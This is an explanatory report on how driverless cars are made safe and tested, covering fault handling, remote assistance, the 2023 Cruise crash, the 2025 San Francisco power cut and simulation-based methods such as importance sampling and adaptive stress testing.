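The benefit depends on how independently the planner and checker fail. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 hours, and the checker catches 99% of such paths. If their failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through about once every million hours. But if a fifth of the dangerous paths result from an undetected object, and the checker relies on the same list of objects, it misses all of those, and a dangerous path gets through about once every 48,000 hours.

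Waymo's documents leave some doubt about whether its validation layer is independent of its main model. The company calls the layer independent, but also says that the objects its main model produces enable safety validation while the car is driving, which suggests that the check relies at least partly on what that model has detected. The layer tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws, but it is not purely rule-based. Waymo describes it as AI-based and says it uses reinforcement learning, so the layer itself also needs assurance.

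A strict checker can also cause needless braking. If the car plans ten times a second and the checker wrongly rejects one path in 100,000, the car will brake or change its path needlessly about every three hours. The rules may also allow a path that a person would avoid, such as the clear lane past a burning vehicle.

Bench2Drive's steering controller could hide a model's errors and even prevent the model from swerving round an obstacle. Developers should therefore test the planner both with and without its checker, and record how often the checker intervenes. Frequent interventions would mean that the car's safety depends heavily on the checker.

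### Why retraining can invalidate old evidence

Ullrich and colleagues point out that developers cannot rely on old safety evidence after changing a model's weights. In a modular system, engineers who retrain the sign detector can repeat its tests and then check its effect on the rest of the car. In an end-to-end model, the same weights may affect sign recognition, spacing and steering, so a change meant to improve one can alter the others.

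If a model passes 10,000 randomly chosen scenarios without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate for such scenarios is below about 3 in 10,000. After retraining, they cannot simply add the old results to the new ones, because that would assume the two versions are equally safe. The scenarios remain useful, especially those that previous versions failed.

The same problem arises when developers train a small model to imitate a large one, as Waymo and Nvidia do. Tests of the large model do not show that the small one behaves the same way in rare situations, so the small model, which runs in the car, needs its own tests. Waymo says it releases an improved driver only after its safety process has confirmed that there is no unreasonable risk.

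A separate checker can preserve some of the safety evidence. If engineers leave the checker unchanged when they retrain the planner, the checker's proofs and component tests remain valid under their original assumptions. Engineers still have to test the two together, because the new planner may propose paths that the old one never did. If the checker takes its list of objects from the retrained model, they also have to remeasure how often that list omits a pedestrian.

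## What does the car do when a part fails or it cannot handle a situation?

When a part fails, a driverless car switches to a backup, drives more cautiously or stops, depending on how much still works. When it meets a situation it cannot handle, it usually stops and requests advice from remote staff. Either response can go wrong. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. In December 2025, Waymo cars blocked streets there during a power cut while they waited for remote staff to answer. Stopping is often the safest choice, but how safe it is depends on where the car stops and for how long.

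### From a fault to a stop

The car must first detect the problem. Software continuously checks whether the computers respond, whether the sensors send plausible data, and whether the brakes and steering follow their commands. A dead sensor is much easier to recognise than an unfamiliar scene, and monitors that look for unfamiliar scenes still raise many false alarms.

The system then has to work out what the car can still do. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, sorted faults into five "degraded states", which are described in an engineering analysis it filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

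| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Works until the end of its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Uses the backup system to slow down and steer clear of places such as junctions |
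| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The last three states all end in a minimal risk condition, although a stop in a traffic lane is riskier than one at the kerb. Draft UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs uses the term "mitigated risk conditions", which seems more accurate.

### Redundant parts

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by shutting down into a harmless state, as a lift does when it stops between floors. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, though perhaps less well. A driverless car needs some fail-operational parts even if it only has to stop. Gentle braking from 100 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes about 14 seconds and 190 metres, and the car has to steer and watch the road throughout. In a car with driver assistance, the driver can take over the steering and watch the road.

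The table gives typical backups and examples of causes that could defeat them.

| Function | Typical backup | Shared cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | A second electronic brake controller | Ice under all four tyres |
| Steering | A second set of motor windings and electronics | A broken mechanical linkage |
| Power | A second battery with separate wiring | Crash damage to both circuits |
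| Computing | A second computer that can bring the car to a stop | The same software error in both |
| Sensing | Other types of sensor with overlapping views | Heavy snow |

Let p be the chance that one of two identical brake controllers fails in a given hour, and β the share of failures whose cause disables both. The chance of losing both in the same hour is roughly

P ≈ p² + βp

If each controller fails once in 100,000 hours, p is 10⁻⁵. With fully independent failures, P would be 10⁻¹⁰. If only 1% of failures have a shared cause, P rises to about 10⁻⁷, which is 1,000 times as high and ten times the ISO 26262 target for dangerous random hardware failures at level D. A third identical controller would hardly help, because it would reduce only the risk from independent failures.

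A backup may also have failed already without anyone noticing. If engineers test it only every 1,000 hours, there is on average a 0.5% chance that it is broken when the main controller fails. From this cause alone, the car would lose both controllers at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 500 times the figure for independent failures. The risk is lower if the car detects that it has lost a backup. If it then drives for another half hour to reach the depot, the chance of losing the remaining controller on the way is about one in 200,000.

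### Handing over to a person

When a Level 3 car cannot continue driving itself, it relies on a person who may have been reading to take over. Research cited in Cruise's filing suggests that attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expect, and about 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. Those people were already driving, whereas someone taking over from an automated system must also look up, find the controls and work out what is happening.

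In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. A car at 100 km/h travels about 55 metres in 2 seconds and 720 metres in 26 seconds. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, led by Bo Zhang, found that people took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and responded faster when the situation was urgent. A person who responds quickly may still swerve into another vehicle if they grab the wheel before understanding the scene.

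UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car starts a stopping manoeuvre, unless a severe failure requires an earlier stop. That is enough for many people but not for the slowest in the experiment. A Level 3 car therefore needs enough redundancy to keep driving during the handover period and then stop by itself if the driver does not respond.

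### Advice from remote staff

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over. Waymo's remote staff answer specific requests from a car but do not watch it continuously, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). The driving system can reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that some American staff can, in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 3 km/h, but that Waymo had used this only in training. Tesla's staff have more power and can take control of a car and drive it at up to 16 km/h, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

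All seven companies told the senator's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. But the report describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The ability to reject advice is a limited safeguard because a car asks for advice when its own software is unsure.

Connection delay matters most when staff drive the car remotely. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and Tesla did not disclose its delays. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. For a stationary car waiting for advice, these delays are unimportant compared with the wait for someone to be free to answer. If the connection fails, cars typically pull over, which they must be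 able to do without help.

None of the seven companies would say how often staff intervene. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. If the whole fleet were driving, they could give each car an average of 1.4 minutes of attention per hour. This staffing works only if the cars handle most driving themselves and few need help at once.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

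On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The times below are counted from when the robotaxi hit her. They come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which draws on the investigation reports.

| Time | Event |
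|---|---|
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.2 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.8 s | The car stops, then almost immediately moves off to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because the trapped pedestrian resists the car's movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds puts the car into a degraded state, which triggers a stop |
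| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. According to an analysis in Cruise's filing by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, only her raised leg was in view of the relevant lidar sensors just before the impact, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore classified the impact as a less severe side collision and tried to move to the outermost lane. After a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.

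Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. This was therefore a failure of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and backup computers running the same program would not have prevented it. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person. The car stopped because of its wheel-speed sensors, which could detect a problem even when the software had not identified the cause. Without them, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

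It is less clear whether the robotaxi should have avoided the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided it by braking 0.78 seconds beforehand, when the pedestrian landed in its lane, but the car sent the braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car had tracked her into the Nissan's path and could have recognised the danger earlier. They largely agree about the second movement. Exponent writes that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

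Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. In the Cruise collision, staff connected within five seconds, so even a short wait might have prevented the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the new version would have kept the car stationary, according to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025). California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging.

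### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car first asked remote staff for confirmation and waited at the junction until someone replied.

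In a fuller account to regulators, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Requests greatly exceeded their usual level from about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The total includes ordinary delays in heavy traffic as well as stops at dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, appears to have confused stops with vehicles when it wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

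The power cut made many cars need remote assistance at once, just as a shared cause can make both brake controllers in a pair fail together. If each of the 829 cars independently needed help 1% of the time, about eight would need it at any moment, and the chance of more than 30 needing it at once would be below one in a million. If a power cut raised the share to 20%, about 166 cars would need help at once, more than twice the number of staff Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. Waiting cars also hold up others. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis.

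According to city records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another fully blocked a street and held up a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and a dispatcher who called Waymo's emergency hotline was still on hold at least eight minutes later. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Immobilised cars also blocked public transport in seven reported incidents.

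Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable problems at dark traffic signals in the first few hours of the power cut. But at about 2:20 pm, firefighters at the substation where the cut began had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. The city received most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, so ending new trips did not quickly clear the streets.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalled cars reflected an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That is mostly right, but requiring confirmation was also a design choice, which Waymo made early in its deployment and had not adapted to a much larger fleet. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in confirmation requests and a way to notify cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests.

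### Is stopping always the cautious choice?

A good argument for stopping is that a stationary car cannot run anyone over, and a stop gives staff time to understand the situation. The Cruise crash supports this, because the pedestrian would have been hurt less if the car had stayed where it was.

But a stationary car can still be an obstacle. On a road with a speed limit of 100 km/h, a driver who takes 2 to 3 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 110 to 140 metres to stop. If a car has stopped just beyond a bend, the driver may not see it in time. Speeds are lower in a city, but a stopped car can delay an ambulance or fire engine and put someone elsewhere at risk. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless vehicles that year, according to slides in City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and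 First Responders* (2023).

Pressure to avoid such stops can lead a car to move when it should stay still. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so readily. A rule that cars must always wait for approval would have made Cruise's failure less likely, because a person could have seen the problem before the car moved. But the same rule would make failures like Waymo's more likely, since its cars were waiting for people who were too busy to reply. A rule that cars must always clear the lane would have the reverse effect.

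A better rule would depend on why the car has stopped. After any suspected collision with a person, it should stay still until someone has checked around and underneath it, even if this blocks the road. At a dark traffic signal, it has no such reason to wait indefinitely, so if no answer arrives within a set time, it could cross when the junction is clear or pull over nearby. A car with a serious fault should leave a live lane only if its remaining sensors, steering and brakes work well enough for it to do so safely.

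Emergency crews also need a quick way to move a car that has stopped in the wrong place. San Francisco firefighters try hand signals first, then speak to Waymo staff through the car's external speaker and microphone. If staff cannot move the car remotely, they may release it for a firefighter to drive. Each step takes a firefighter away from the emergency, and Waymo and city officials agree that the company relies too much on first responders to remove its vehicles.

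The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told regulators that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rule-making needed to address. The city has the stronger case, because Waymo's improvements deal mainly with traffic lights that have lost power. An earthquake could also cut mobile connections and block roads, leaving hundreds of cars to find somewhere to stop at the same time without remote advice.

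## How can rare dangers be tested before a car meets them?

Developers can test for many rare dangers by making them common in simulation and correcting the results for how rarely those dangers occur on the road. In 2023, researchers used this approach to estimate crash rates with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer tests. But a simulator can produce only the dangers that its designers' models allow, and its simulated sensors and road users differ from real ones. Developers therefore still need test tracks and road trials to check the simulator and find what it leaves out.

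### From a general situation to an exact test

Scenario-based testing usually narrows a situation in three steps. A functional scenario describes it in words, a logical scenario gives a range for each relevant quantity, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. The values below are illustrative.

| Step | Parked vans | Cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | A vehicle changes lanes just ahead of the car |
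| Logical | Car at 20–50 km/h; pedestrian appears 5–40 m ahead | Gap of 5–50 m; car 0–15 m/s faster |
| Concrete | 50 km/h; 12 m | 10 m; 5 m/s faster |

A team at the University of Michigan worked through the cut-in in detail. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, could not set the speed of the car under test, so they defined each case by the gap and the difference in speed. They took 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset to see which combinations occur in traffic, and rated each case by how hard the car must brake. If the other vehicle keeps a steady speed, the required deceleration is roughly

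a = (Δv)²/2d

where Δv is the difference in speed and d the gap. The concrete case in the table needs only 1.25 m/s², but a car that is 10 m/s faster needs 5 m/s². If the gap is also only 5 metres, it needs 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage.

Cases in the high-risk group required harder braking than drivers had used in about 99% of the recorded cut-ins. The researchers left out cases harder than any a human driver had managed, then chose 36 of the rest, with extra cases from the high-risk group. They ran each case three times because the software may respond differently each time, and counted a single collision as a failure.

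Autoware, an open-source driving system, passed all 36 simulated cases in which another vehicle cut in front of it. But it hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs in which someone crossed the road outside a crosswalk, and it passed the tests for only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested.

### Simulators, tracks and roads

Each place to test makes a different part of the situation real.

| Method | What is real | Main limit |
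|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The driving software | Sensors, vehicles and people may behave unrealistically |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and some of the car's computers, sensors or controllers | The road and traffic are still simulated |
| Test track | The whole car | Few scenarios, with dummies instead of people |
| Track with virtual traffic | The car and the road | The car's sensors cannot detect the virtual vehicles directly |
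| Public road | Everything | Rare dangers seldom appear, and strangers share the risk |

Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles*, recommend combining simulation, track tests and road trials. Simulation suits dangerous cases and large numbers of tests, while track tests show how the real brakes and tyres respond. Road trials can uncover new problems, which engineers then recreate in simulation with many variations. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor actual driving is enough on its own to decide confidently to release a system.

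### The cost of waiting for a crash

The simplest way to estimate a crash rate is to simulate ordinary traffic many times and count the crashes. If the probability of a crash in one run is p, the typical relative error after n runs is about

1/√(np)

If the probability of a crash is one in a million per run, estimating it with a 10% error takes 100 million simulated runs, which produce about 100 crashes, give or take 10. At ten seconds of computing per run, a single computer needs about 32 years, and waiting for crashes on real roads takes even longer. The developer also has to repeat the runs after retraining the model.

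*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains that dangerous events are rare and scattered among an enormous number of possible combinations of positions, speeds and manoeuvres, so engineers cannot simply list the dangerous combinations and test those.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous cases more common and then gives each one less weight. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is

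p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one of every 10,000 ordinary runs, and the car crashes in 1% of them. The crash rate is therefore one in a million. Engineers now make the cut-in happen in half of all test runs, so the car crashes in 0.5% of runs. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimate is

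0.005 × 0.0002 = 0.000001

which is the correct rate. About 20,000 runs are enough for a typical error of 10%, instead of 100 million.

The estimate is correct on average only if the test can produce every kind of crash that real traffic can, and even then it can mislead. Suppose the car has a second, unknown weakness that also causes one crash per million ordinary runs. The test makes everything except cut-ins half as common, so 20,000 runs have only a 1% chance of including such a crash. The engineers will almost certainly report half the true rate, with a small error margin. If they do see the second kind of crash, its weight of 2 will push the estimate to about 50 times the true rate.

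Developers learn more per kilometre of road trials by choosing difficult routes, but the raw crash rate then reflects those routes rather than ordinary driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) suggests that importance sampling could correct for this.

Another technique, subset simulation, approaches the rare event in stages. Engineers find the most dangerous tenth of runs, then the most dangerous tenth of a new set of runs similar to those, and repeat. Six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. In an ideal case, estimating that probability with a 10% error takes about 32,000 runs. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar methods, but said these methods are limited in scenarios with many variables.

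### Dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling needs a good q, which is hard to choose by hand when dozens of vehicles can each brake, accelerate or change lanes at any moment. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., Nature, 2023) trains a neural network to choose q. The surrounding vehicles mostly drive as people do, but at selected moments the network raises the probability that one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in.

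Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to train a network to cause crashes because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is why they call the method "dense". In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The dense method learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary method made no progress.

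To improve the estimate, the researchers used a reward that penalises crashes with large weights, rather than one that simply maximises the number of crashes. A crash has a large weight when the test produces it too rarely compared with real traffic, and a few such crashes can make the estimate unstable.

The table shows how many tests were necessary to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

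| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common. After weighting, the rate for each type of crash agreed with the rate in 234 million runs of ordinary simulated traffic. This is strong evidence that the weighting works within that simulator.

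The speed-ups do not include the computing needed to train the simulated traffic. The method varied only road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, not conditions such as weather. In the track tests, a real car running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles, so the results still depended on simulated drivers.

### Testing whole journeys

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) combines fixed scenarios with a statistical test in continuous traffic. The fixed scenarios, like a driving test, check whether the car has basic skills. The statistical test estimates how often the car crashes and can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for.

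Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, with an estimated crash rate of 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate used for comparison. An earlier run in *TeraSim* (2025) gave a rate of 4.16, about 2,000 times the human rate it used. The multiple fell partly because the later paper used a human crash rate 61% higher, so the drop overstates Autoware's improvement.

These figures are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, which use different software. They also don't cover all of Autoware, because the researchers gave it the exact positions of all other vehicles instead of making it detect them. A complete system could do worse.

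The specific failures were probably more useful to developers than the overall rate. At one roundabout, Autoware got stuck when another vehicle intruded slightly from a particular position. The developers fixed this after the team reported it. In other runs, Autoware had right of way and kept going until it was too late to avoid a vehicle that was clearly not going to stop. It also stopped in the middle of a junction for a vehicle facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights.

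A Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, passed all ten cases that the team tried on a real track. This is weak evidence, because even if the cases had been a random sample, ten passes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

Simulations of dangerous situations can also serve as training data. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on near misses as well as crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's test facility. Near misses are about 1,000 times as common as crashes in simulated tests and include examples of successful escapes. But a developer who trains on the test scenarios needs new ones for the final assessment, since the model may have learned to handle only the old ones.

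### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way to make a system fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrated it on software that prevents aircraft collisions. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk. At each step, a reinforcement-learning program chose how the pedestrian moved and how large the car's sensor errors were. Its reward was

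- 0 for a collision
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance to the pedestrian) if the run ended without one
- −log(1 + M) at every other step, where M measures how unusual the chosen movements and errors are.

The program therefore ranks a collision that needs only slightly unusual behaviour above one that needs a pedestrian to sprint and every sensor to fail. The car's simple driving model did not react to people until they were in the road, and the program used this weakness to cause collisions.

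Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing tends to return the same type of failure repeatedly, often one that no driver could have avoided. They changed the reward to include rules of the road and a measure of how much failures differ from each other, which produced a more varied and useful set of failures.

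Early studies used simple driving models, but *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In each run, another vehicle cut in while the test program added errors to the truck's estimate of its position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random errors, but it crashed in almost 95% of 300 runs with errors chosen by adaptive stress testing.

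The program was searching for errors that cause a crash, so this result does not mean the truck is dangerous. Another method used a diffusion model, the kind of generator behind many AI images, and trained it on the most dangerous 30% of its own samples in each round. It found only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and required errors that were much more likely to occur. The planner could have prevented five of the nine, and the other four were physically unavoidable.

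How likely a failure seems depends on the assumptions made about sensor errors. Warner and colleagues calculated the probability of a run by treating the error at each moment as independent. Under that assumption, an error that points left for several seconds is extremely improbable. But a slightly misaligned sensor would produce such an error, so the method may rank a realistic failure among the least likely.

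### Generating what the sensors record

End-to-end models take in sensor data, so testers cannot simply give them a list of objects as the Michigan team did with Autoware. The simulator has to produce images and lidar points. One approach is to build the scene in three dimensions, as in a computer game, or reconstruct it from recordings. Another is to use a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded drives to generate what the sensors would record next:

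oₜ₊₁ ~ p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, aₜ)

At step t, the tested system receives the generated sensor data oₜ and chooses the car's action aₜ, and the world model then generates the next step. Some world models let engineers add snow or an extra pedestrian without building the scene by hand.

Liu and colleagues say NVIDIA's Omniverse and Cosmos could extend their tests to end-to-end models, but they consider accurate simulation of human driving over long periods an unsolved problem. A pedestrian generated by a world model might walk behind a van and never reappear, and the car would pass a test it should have failed. A world model also has the same gaps as its training data. If a developer trains both the world model and the driving model on recordings with few children in fog, the simulator may draw children badly in fog, where the car most needs testing.

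Even with realistic images, engineers need to know how probable the generated event is in real traffic to estimate a crash rate by importance sampling.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Developers can also start with real crashes. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes how the company collected records of every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, excluded those outside its cars' operating conditions, and reconstructed the rest. Claims Journal (2021) reports 72 reconstructed crashes, 20 of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo ran 91 simulations, putting its simulated car in the place of each vehicle in turn, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Waymo suggests its self-driving cars could have prevented fatal crashes*.

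In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), the simulated car prevented every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it. It did so without emergency manoeuvres, mostly by obeying the rules that the human driver had broken. When it replaced the other driver, who had to respond to the first driver's mistake, it prevented an estimated 82% of crashes.

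This comparison is unfair to people, because the sample contains only cases in which human drivers failed to avoid a crash. Waymo therefore built NIEON, a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) explains that the model's response time depends on the situation and is longer when a danger develops slowly. No real person is always this attentive, so NIEON is a harder standard than an average driver.

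Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared Waymo's system with the attentive-driver model in 16 simulated conflicts from the Chandler crashes. Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model by 84%, so Waymo's system left less than half as much risk. This is a good result against a demanding benchmark, but 16 conflicts in one suburb are a small sample, and Waymo tested its own system. Simulations based on past human crashes also cannot reveal mistakes that only an automated car would make, such as when a Cruise car tried to pull over with a pedestrian underneath it.

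Waymo uses the same benchmark on a much larger set of tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. One software release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor because it slowed down in situations where the older version would have passed. It still met the acceptance criteria, so Waymo did no further testing. A new version can therefore meet a fixed benchmark while doing worse than the last one, so developers also need to compare successive versions.

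### Unrealistic road users

When recorded traffic is replayed in a simulation, the recorded drivers cannot react to anything new. After a Waymo test driver takes over, engineers simulate what the car would have done otherwise. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the test driver did, the recorded vehicle behind may appear to hit it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that Waymo then simulates the other driver too. This removes the false crash, but the result then depends on how quickly the simulated driver brakes.

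Simulated road users trained to cause crashes may accelerate until the moment of impact, whereas a real driver would usually brake or swerve. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tries to correct this by finding real crashes that resemble the simulated scene and using them to guide the road users.

Importance sampling gives implausible behaviour little weight, but only if P(x) is accurate. If the traffic model assumes that drivers make a certain dangerous manoeuvre once in 100,000 trips and they actually make it once in 20,000, the estimated rate of the resulting crashes will be a fifth of the true rate. More runs will make the estimate more precise but will not correct this error.

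### Coverage and unforeseen scenarios

A million test scenarios may repeat the same few situations. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes an evaluation in which only 4 scenarios were distinct, while another 48 differed from them only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive. It also criticises tests that add up failures without accounting for how often the scenarios occur on real roads. *Dynasto* (2026) removes near-duplicates and groups the remaining failures by the events that led to them, so that developers can count kinds of failure instead of failed runs.

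Coverage measures record how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the tests have reached. Testing every combination of conditions is rarely practical, as with the camera faults that Shahbeigi and colleagues listed. For ten conditions with five values each, fewer than 100 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, but they may miss a danger that arises only when low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian in grey clothing occur together. A high coverage score also means little if the list of conditions is incomplete.

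Simulated continuous traffic can produce situations that nobody wrote down, such as the one that trapped Autoware at the roundabout. But that simulator already contained roundabouts and vehicles that enter them. It had no mirrors, so it could not have produced the pedestrian with a large mirror. Developers depend on road driving to find such cases. Waymo reviewed occasions when a test driver prevented a collision by taking over, and checked whether its scenarios covered them.

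Tests should cover ordinary driving as well as rare and strange events. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving self-driving vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A developer who tests only extreme cases could therefore miss most of the crashes. This does not mean that ordinary situations are more dangerous per mile, because most driving is ordinary.

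### Checking the simulator

Draft UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs covers frameworks for assessing whether a simulation is credible. Engineers run the same concrete scenario in simulation and on a track, then compare the results. Small differences matter most when the simulated car only just avoids a collision. Suppose braking slows the car at 7.5 m/s² in simulation but at 7 m/s² in reality. If the simulated car stops from 50 km/h half a metre short of a pedestrian, the real car would hit the pedestrian at about 9 km/h.

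Simulated sensor data needs a separate check. Engineers can recreate a recorded street in the simulator and run the same detector on the real and simulated data. The detector should not only have similar average scores on both, but also miss the same pedestrians for about the same number of frames. Track tests have a similar weakness because they use dummies in place of real road users. Fernández Llorca and colleagues want evidence that the dummies represent real road users and are visible to the sensors.

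The Michigan researchers checked their simulated traffic by running it with only simulated human drivers. These drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records, and the mix of crash types was similar to that in the city of Ann Arbor. The team had no real data to check the simulated traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights against. The comparison also cannot show how people behave around a driverless car, which they may treat differently from one with a driver.

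A simulator's predictions of the most serious crashes are the hardest to check because so few of these crashes happen. Engineers can partly get around this by predicting more frequent events before a road trial, such as how often the car will brake hard or come within a metre of another road user, and comparing the predictions with what happens. If the simulator predicts five hard stops per 1,000 miles and the car makes twelve, the simulator's estimate of the crash rate deserves little trust. A correct prediction is encouraging, though the simulator may still be wrong about how many close calls would end in a collision.

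## Do driverless cars crash less often than human drivers?

Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers in the American cities where they operate, and the difference is large for crashes that injure people. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles. An independent study of the first 50 million of those miles found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to establish a lower death rate with confidence. Nobody can do the same calculation for most other companies, because they do not publish their mileage.

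### How many miles are enough

American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they have a lower death rate.

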